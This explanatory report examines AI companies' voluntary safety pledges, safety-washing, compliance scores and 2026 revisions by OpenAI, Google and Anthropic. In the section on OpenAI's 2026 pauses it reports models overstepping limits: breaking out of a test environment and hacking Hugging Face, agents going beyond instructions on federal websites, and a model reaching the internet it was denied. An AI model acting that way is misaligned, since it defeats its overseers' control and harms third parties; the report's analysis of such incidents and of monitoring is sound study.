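# Voluntary AI safety pledges: whether companies gain from promises they later loosen, and how to judge them

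## What is safety-washing, and when is a safety pledge broken?

A voluntary AI safety pledge is an AI developer's public promise to do something, or refrain from something, for safety when no law requires it. The best-known pledges concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the severe harms they might cause, such as helping with biological or chemical weapons, enabling large-scale cyberattacks, or escaping their developers' control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others have made such pledges since 2023, sometimes alone and sometimes in groups that a government convened. Several have since weakened or dropped some of their promises.

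Companies that loosen their safety pledges are accused of safety-washing, meaning that their safety talk was advertising all along, and of breaking a promise. People often confuse the two accusations, but either can be true without the other, and they take different evidence to prove.

### The main pledges

- 21 July 2023, the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accept a list of commitments on testing, security and disclosure, which Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, reviewed soon afterwards.
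- September 2023 onwards, company safety frameworks. Anthropic publishes the first, and by December 2025 twelve developers have one, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).
- 21 May 2024, the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies undertake to publish a framework before the next summit, in France; more names join the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) later.
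- August 2026, the White House. Leading developers and US officials meet and settle on a voluntary framework for frontier models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.
- 29 September 2026, the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign an accord on controls and audits that President Trump calls "morally binding", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported; it creates no new regulatory requirements, Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, added.

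A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for its most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines these frameworks as policies on how companies identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Usually, the company names the harms it fears most and sets capability thresholds, the points at which a model is capable enough to make such a harm realistic. It then tests how close its models are to those thresholds. When a model nears one, the company adds safeguards against misuse by customers and against theft of the model's weights (the trained model's numerical parameters, which a thief could copy and run). Stricter frameworks also state when the company will hold back a release or stop development.

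METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The other four include no such conditions. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so the practice is no longer wholly voluntary there, though developers still write their own frameworks.

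Most frameworks work through if-then commitments. If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's framework, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The tripwire is a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model has that ability, the company may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. If the company cannot do both, it should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

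The rule appeals partly because people can agree on it even if they disagree about when such models will arrive. Those who expect them very late, or never, give up little beyond running some tests. But it is hard to tell when the "if" condition has been met. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which novices would try to build and release a real weapon, so developers rely on easier tests, and a model can look harmless because the testers prompted it badly. As a partial remedy, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, where developers add safeguards when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, before anyone is sure it has crossed it.

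### Safety-washing

The word "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", the term for companies misleadingly presenting themselves or their products as good for the environment. Scholl (2022), in the LessWrong post *Safetywashing*, gave the example of a butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron. Scholl reported that Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements that feature it. Scholl confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist, but traced the spending claim to a book unfriendly to Chevron and warned that it might mislead. As AI safety drew more money and attention, Scholl expected more people to misleadingly present their projects as good for safety, and wanted a word that would make this easier to notice. A commenter replied that people in AI ethics had been using the word in 2018.

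Six months later, *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) defined the term more fully as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not the case. According to Vaintrob, a company can do this by picking whichever idea of safety suits it, by using the word "safety" for other things the public likes, or by setting up a safety team, showing it to journalists and giving it little power.

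Both posts use the example of a hotel bathroom sign that asks guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, which also cuts the hotel's laundry bill. Scholl guessed that these signs do a little net good and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. But the signs are suspect because hotels would probably worry less about water if it cost less. Safety-washing by AI companies can likewise do some good, and it doesn't require anyone to intend a deception. A company full of sincere people can still give the public a false picture if its press releases include their sincere statements but leave out the awkward ones. Good intentions and some good results are therefore weaker defences against a charge of safety-washing than they sound.

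Vaintrob's list of the harms of safety-washing includes confusion about what matters and a false sense of security. Two other harms on the list relate directly to what a company can gain. People who believe a company's safety claims may work for it or fund it when they otherwise wouldn't have. And a company that is already seen as safe has less reason to do the safety work.

One reader of Vaintrob's post objected that anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, while nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, and that the term "safety-washing" could become a "bludgeon" against people who prefer a different approach. Vaintrob granted the point but doubted that the right answers on climate or humane farming are much clearer. The objection applies to Scholl's AI example, a startup that described teaching models to use every software interface in the world as the "safest path to general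 intelligence". Whether that counts as safety-washing depends on whether the plan helps, and Scholl knew of the plan only from the company's website. The objection applies less to pledges, because people can check whether a company published a report it had promised, whatever they think of its research.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word more narrowly, for gains in general capability that developers present as progress in safety.

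### How firm is the statement?

Whether a company broke a pledge depends on how much it committed to do, and company statements range from wishes to promises with deadlines.

The weakest pledges are aspirations. In the last item of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text of the 2023 pledge, companies agree to support AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and early cancer detection. Almost any AI company can meet this commitment without changing what it does.

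A statement of intention is a little firmer. Google DeepMind's first framework set out dangerous capability levels and a range of safeguards but didn't match the safeguards to the levels. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the company said it intended to do so in a later version. Someone who states an intention is reporting a plan. If the plan changes, people may be disappointed, but the speaker deceived them only if he or she never had that plan.

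An if-then commitment binds a company only when a stated condition is met. Meta wrote in its framework that if a model reached the company's "critical" risk threshold and no mitigation worked, "we will stop development". Meta itself judges whether those conditions are met, and a developer in that position has a motive not to find that they are. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting its own rules, since crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which expresses an intention rather than a conditional commitment.

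An unconditional promise is the firmest kind of pledge. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the sixteen signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. This promise has a specific output and a deadline, and it does not depend on rivals' actions or test results.

One document can contain pledges of different strengths. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) contains plans that the company expects to carry out whatever other developers do, public goals that are "not hard commitments", and recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot commit to following alone. Readers tend to assume the strongest kind of commitment. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceded that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic had bound itself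 irrevocably, although the company could always revise the policy.

### What counts as breaking a pledge

A company violates a pledge when the pledge is in force, its conditions hold, and the company does not do what it promised. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI are clear cases. All four were among the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments, which required them to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025. In December 2025 none of them was among the twelve developers with a framework, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all four as signatories that have yet to publish one.

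In an earlier pledge, made at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. That looks bad, but unless a pledge names a date, it is hard to tell whether a company has broken it or has not yet fulfilled it.

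Openly changing a pledge before it requires anything is different from violating it. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It announced the change and argued for it, and Williams and Freund note that the change lowered no safeguard already in operation. Anthropic also keeps a dated public log of its amendments. On this account, the company removed the pause pledge but did not violate it. Open withdrawal can still be a problem, however, because the whole value of an if-then commitment lies in what the company will do once the condition is met. A developer that withdraws one while the condition is still approaching has benefited from whatever credit the pledge earned without having to do what it promised, and no one can identify a day on which it broke the pledge.

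A quiet change to a pledge is worse than an open one of the same size, because staff, customers and officials go on relying on the old wording. The Seoul signatories wrote that their approaches might evolve, and that they would explain any changes, with reasons, in public updates. Even Anthropic's well-publicised rewrite of its policy partly fell short of this. Williams and Freund found that the new text dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, without explanation. They suspect that Anthropic had come to think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe, and they point out that cyber operations had never been a formal category. These changes were minor, but Anthropic should have explained them.

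A company can also meet the letter of a pledge and miss its purpose. Cohere signed at Seoul and published a framework, and METR counts it among the twelve. The risks in the framework are mostly everyday ones: malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are real harms, and a company might reasonably put them first, but they are far from the extreme case in the Seoul text, where a developer must not build a model at all because nothing can make the risk tolerable. The 2023 White House commitments left an even wider gap, because their promises about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the best model the company already has. A developer could release several slightly weaker models without having to publish a report on any of them.

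### Washing without breaking, and breaking without washing

The 2023 commitments also show how a company could safety-wash while keeping its word. The signatories agreed to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, but Ee and O'Brien noticed that the text did not explicitly say how the results would inform the decision to release. A company could therefore test a model, find it dangerous, release it anyway and still have kept the pledge. If it then cited the testing as proof that the product was safe, it would mislead its customers but still pass an audit of compliance. To detect this, an outsider would need to know what the testers found and what the managers did about it.

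A company can also make a pledge sincerely and later drop it. Anthropic's pause commitment is the closest example, if one accepts the company's argument that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful of them would set the pace. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to largely agree with the justification. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. Dropping a pledge for such reasons is not evidence that it was a sham when the company made it.

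It does not clear the company of safety-washing either. Williams and Freund also record the complaint that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding, although an escape clause in a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. In their view, Anthropic failed to correct that impression. This complaint concerns the years when the original pledge was in place, so it would apply even if Anthropic had never changed the pledge.

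## How well have AI companies kept their safety pledges?

The largest AI companies have done much of the testing and publishing they promised, as far as outsiders can tell. Their record is worse on promises that would make them stop work or give up something valuable, and they have weakened several of those.

### Scores on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on a single set of pledges. It scores the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

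The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the text describing a practice such as external red-teaming or a program for detecting insider threats. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the excerpt described, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

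The average score was 53.3% in the results of the published paper, though its abstract gives 54% and other versions give 52% or 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the public reporting commitment, one of eight, required companies to publish evidence of their actions. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected, and there are good security reasons to disclose little. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. Eight companies also scored zero on bug bounties, which are rewards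 for outsiders who report flaws. Those zeros are harder to excuse, because a company that offers a reward has good reason to advertise it.

The method can also give companies too much credit. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they make no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnership with two child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. So the 53.3% is not the share of promises that companies kept, which could be higher or lower.

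The scores also don't show that the pledges changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the group that signed in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, high scores partly reflect things the companies would have done anyway.

### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. For the July edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the results beside the White House scores.

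| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade for safety framework | White House score, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | 76.7% (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | 66.7% |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | did not sign |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | did not sign |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | did not sign |
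| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | did not sign |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | did not sign |

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Weakening a pledge is very different from removing it, though, and OpenAI's framework still required the company to halt development in some circumstances.

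Some of the same companies were publicly calling for restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had expressed support for a pause. But none of the companies offered to stop first, and the Future of Life Institute points out that each proposal would take effect only if several well-funded companies, in several countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

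The institute is not neutral. It has long pushed for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, as Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure". One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Neither measures how safely a company builds its models. Four companies did not answer the survey, including all three that failed. Not answering may have lowered their grades, or careless companies may be less likely to answer. These problems affect the grades more than the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old and new documents.

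Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open-source developers. Customers can download the weights of Mistral's models, so they decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to add. The company also argued that it is dangerous for a few firms to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. The first objection is fair for safeguards that only a company running its own models can apply. But releasing weights doesn't prevent Mistral from publishing the framework it promised at Seoul, which it has yet to do.

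### What OpenAI and Google changed

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and people familiar with it told reporters that it never got close to the promised share. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research. It did not replace its pledge of computing power.

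OpenAI can argue that it has not technically broken its pledge. The 20% referred to the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, which is small by its present standards, and the four years run until July 2027. The company may yet use that much on alignment, or may already have done so. But it promised the computing power to a team that no longer exists, and outsiders have no figures with which to check the total. The pledge is therefore nearly impossible to audit, even though it specified an amount and a period.

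Google's pledge on weapons was easier to check. Its 2018 AI principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". In February 2025 Google deleted the list. It now promises human oversight and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, justified the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI and saying that democracies should lead. Google replaced a ban on certain products with a process for judging them case by case. It had said in 2018 that it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training, so the Future of Life Institute goes too far in listing it among companies that "previously banned military applications".

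Under the White House commitments, Google agreed to publish a report, including safety test results, on every significant new model within their scope. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, but published no safety documentation for it until mid-April. A fuller version followed at the end of that month. Google said that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation at general availability. Google didn't change the commitment's wording, and because the commitment sets no deadline, Google can argue that it complied. Still, a safety report published three weeks after a model's release doesn't help people who used the model in the meantime, and calling a widely available model "experimental" doesn't make it less risky.

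OpenAI's other reversal concerns what it will do if a competitor is careless. Its first framework (OpenAI, 2023), adopted that December, limited the release and further development of models according to their risk. Fortune (2025) summarized the old rule as a promise not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The rule applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so OpenAI could release a dangerous model once safeguards had lowered its risk enough.

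In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dropped the "low" and "medium" levels on the grounds that they had played no part in the company's decisions. The new version still requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capabilities. But if another developer releases a system with High or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may now lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

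Fortune reported that the change could allow OpenAI to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The text of the change is narrower, allowing OpenAI to weaken its safeguards but not remove them. OpenAI reasons that a rival's system could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own precautions would achieve less.

That argument is reasonable for one company in one case, but it works badly as a general rule. Once one dangerous system is available, a second adds less risk than the first did, so every later developer can conclude that weaker safeguards are acceptable. Requiring OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than its rival slows this decline but does not stop it, because OpenAI's standard still depends on that of a less careful company. OpenAI also makes all these judgments itself, and its leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety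 group. The best part of the clause is the duty to announce any adjustment, since outsiders might otherwise never learn that OpenAI had used it.

The same revision removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. OpenAI said the dangers of persuasive AI did not fit its definition of severe harm, which covers only events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It said it would address the risks of persuasion through its usage policies. Fortune reported that experts were split over the revision as a whole, and that several praised OpenAI for voluntarily publishing an updated framework.

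### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most advanced models. Critics of the weakened pause pledges had feared that no company would do this.

The first pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after the two weeks were over, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that research in other areas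 and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI described this as a choice, saying "We wanted to take the time necessary to meet those standards". It did not cite the passage in its framework that comes closest to requiring a pause. Under that passage, if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

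On 7 August OpenAI determined that its then-unreleased model Astra might have reached that level. It confirmed this only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. On a strict reading, the halt clause therefore did not yet apply during the first pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the start of that pause to July, before even the preliminary finding.

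The clause would also have been easy to satisfy, because it requires only that OpenAI specify its safeguards, and OpenAI decides which ones are good enough. In the framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document "before reaching such a level with any model". It does not seem to have done so. In August the company was still rewriting the framework, and when it announced that Astra was Critical, it pointed readers to the version from April 2025.

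The second pause began with a training run on 20 September, when a model that was supposed to have no access to the live internet reached it. OpenAI stopped that run and then "decided to pause" all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon reported that the wider halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. The pause ended on 1 October, by the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

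There is a stronger case that a written pledge required OpenAI to stop this time. By then the company had designated Astra as Critical, and its framework required adequate safeguards for such models during development as well as at release. OpenAI had just found a hole in its safeguards. But when there is evidence that safeguards are not working, the framework requires the company to check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It does not explicitly require the company to stop.

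OpenAI gave a different reason. Its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the internet. Safety cases were not yet a settled commitment either. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. By its own account, OpenAI chose to pause both times and was not fulfilling a written pledge.

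The pauses still count in OpenAI's favour. The company reported that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. But both pauses followed failures that OpenAI had to fix anyway. If-then commitments are supposed to make a company stop before an accident, when a test shows that a model has become dangerous. OpenAI did cite a warning of that sort, the early evidence about Astra, but it also cited a break-in that had already happened.

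Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

### Which pledges survive

Companies most reliably keep the pledges that also serve their business. All 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since reporting capabilities also advertises the models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

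Pledges also last when the law requires them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices match California's and the European Union's rules, and left the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. The company can still rewrite the Preparedness Framework whenever it likes, but abandoning the governance framework would be risky. However, the law may do more to keep such documents in place than to keep their contents strong. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers had published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

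Companies have been worst at keeping promises to hold back while rivals go ahead. Google cited global competition when it dropped its weapons pledge, OpenAI changed its framework to let it relax its safeguards if a rival is careless, and Anthropic made a similar argument when it withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026. Competing priorities inside companies have also undermined promises. OpenAI's alignment team lost computing power to other projects, and Google's safety report was late because the company released the model first. In both cases, safety staff had to compete with colleagues who wanted the same computers or an earlier launch, and neither promise named anyone outside the company who could insist that it be kept.

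Vague pledges also survive, but only because they are so hard to break. A company can always claim to be advancing privacy or working to manage the risks of AI. The pledges that have visibly failed tend to be specific enough for someone to notice, so counting each company's broken promises can make the companies that wrote their pledges more carefully look worse.

OpenAI's pauses also show that a company can do more than its pledges require even while loosening them. But the first lasted two weeks and the second eleven days, too short to show whether OpenAI would hold back for months while a competitor overtook it, which is the situation the original pause pledges were written for.

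## What did Anthropic promise in 2023, and what did it change in 2026?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The February 2026 revision removed what many readers had taken to be the central promise, that Anthropic would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic and its critics agree that this was a large change, but disagree about how firm the promise had been and therefore how much the company took back.

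### The 2023 policy and its exits

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that crossed a capability threshold required the safeguards of the next level. Anthropic later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

When Anthropic announced the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures. It also said that amendments "must be approved by the board" after the board had consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the company's directors. The board didn't need the trust's consent, and nobody outside the company could block an amendment.

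The 2023 documents support two readings. In the policy's first paragraph, Anthropic made "a public commitment to a concrete framework" and said in the same sentence that the framework would "evolve over time". Some readers took the policy as a promise to pause, while others took it as a rule that would last until the board changed it.

Anthropic's later wording favours the first reading. In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic described the RSP as a promise "not to train or deploy" any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That summary leaves out the word "implicitly", so if people came to think the promise was firm, they got that idea from Anthropic itself.

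The policy also had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund traced how it broadened from version to version. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

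An exception to the pause that had been reserved for emergencies now covered ordinary competition. The changelog's list of the most notable changes in that version doesn't mention this, so anyone who had read the 2023 policy and then relied on the changelog would have missed the amendment that weakened the pause most.

### An earlier dispute about the frontier

Some people believed that Anthropic had also promised, before the RSP existed, not to advance the state of the art. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had said in a podcast interview that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building far bigger models than other developers. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled coming away from an October 2022 conversation with Amodei thinking that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly had a similar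 impression.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented it as better than its rivals. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise.

The evidence that Anthropic broke a promise is weak. Nobody produced a written promise, and an Anthropic employee who had looked into the company's strategy before joining didn't remember getting the impression that it had made one. Even if it had, releasing Claude 3 might not have broken the promise, because the model was only slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 on most tests and behind a newer version of GPT-4 on some.

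There is better evidence that Anthropic gave different audiences different impressions. In a leaked pitch to investors, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That is hard to reconcile with a plan to stay behind, although a company could in principle train the best model and not release it. Critics complained that Anthropic had never cleared up the vagueness and had benefited from it, since safety-minded engineers would rather work for a company that isn't racing.

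Anthropic is now explicit about the effects of leading the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that a leading company is better placed to pull the others towards safer practices, but conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

This dispute made the RSP more important. When critics complained that Anthropic was advancing the frontier of AI capabilities, its defenders could reply that the company had never promised not to, and that critics should hold it to the RSP instead.

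### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

The October 2024 version added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, and new reports on capabilities and safeguards. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic also stopped using tests fixed in advance, extended the longest interval between full evaluations from three months to six, and dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because the science of evaluation couldn't yet support a precise number.

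In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have had to say what counted as an ASL-4 model before it had an ASL-3 model. Critics said that year that it had dropped the commitment quietly.

The charge is partly right, but the changelog does disclose the removal and gives a reason, that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. However, the entry is headed "Iterative Commitment" and opens with a new promise to re-examine the thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level. The removal comes in the second sentence, so a hurried reader would take the change for an addition.

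The timing also looks bad. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, within about two months of dropping the commitment, so it dropped the promise shortly before it would have had to keep it.

Anthropic did something similar on May 14th of that year, when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The old standard had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) than from a theft by one of a few employees. The argument is sensible, but it is less convincing because Anthropic made it in the same month that it had to meet the standard.

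### Version 3.0

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, the same week as a public dispute with the Pentagon. The new version no longer described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

The old policy required Anthropic to protect model weights against state-level thieves at ASL-4. Version 3.0 made this a recommendation to the whole industry instead. The old policy also set a lower threshold for automated research: a model that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Anthropic had promised that, at that threshold, it would develop an "affirmative case" that it had made the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the promise.

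Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. It could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards at the higher levels were very hard for one company to achieve. It had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. The company deserves some credit for that, because few outsiders would have noticed the loose definitions.

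The new policy has a short list of things Anthropic says it will do whatever its rivals do, mainly keeping its ASL-3 protections or better ones. It also has a longer list of things Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do, which Anthropic promises only to promote. At the highest threshold, for instance, a developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe with its models, and that its own chief executive couldn't get around the rules on using them.

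Two new kinds of document replace the old system. One is the Risk Report, due every three to six months. In it, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer must approve each report. If Anthropic is going ahead partly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need.

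The second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists dated goals that Anthropic grades itself on. In February the company set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as its bug bounty participants combined. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October 2026. The goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic judged the result itself, but it was a specific research target and the company had said in advance that it might fail.

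The promise to delay survives in an appendix on competitors.

| What Anthropic must conclude | What it then promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has matched them |
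| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" here means able to automate or greatly accelerate research. A model's ability to help terrorists make a biological weapon would not by itself trigger any of the promised delays.

The two promises to delay also leave a large gap. One applies when Anthropic is far ahead and the other when all its close rivals are careful, so neither applies in a tight race with one careless competitor. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for that situation. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy began with strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if rivals didn't match them, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or Anthropic has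 a clear lead.

This matters even if the two policies would lead to the same outcome. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to invoke an exception and defend it to go ahead, whereas now it can go ahead by default.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published the fullest defence of it. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, so he has a large personal stake in the company. That is a reason to check his arguments. Most of them can be checked, and several count against Anthropic.

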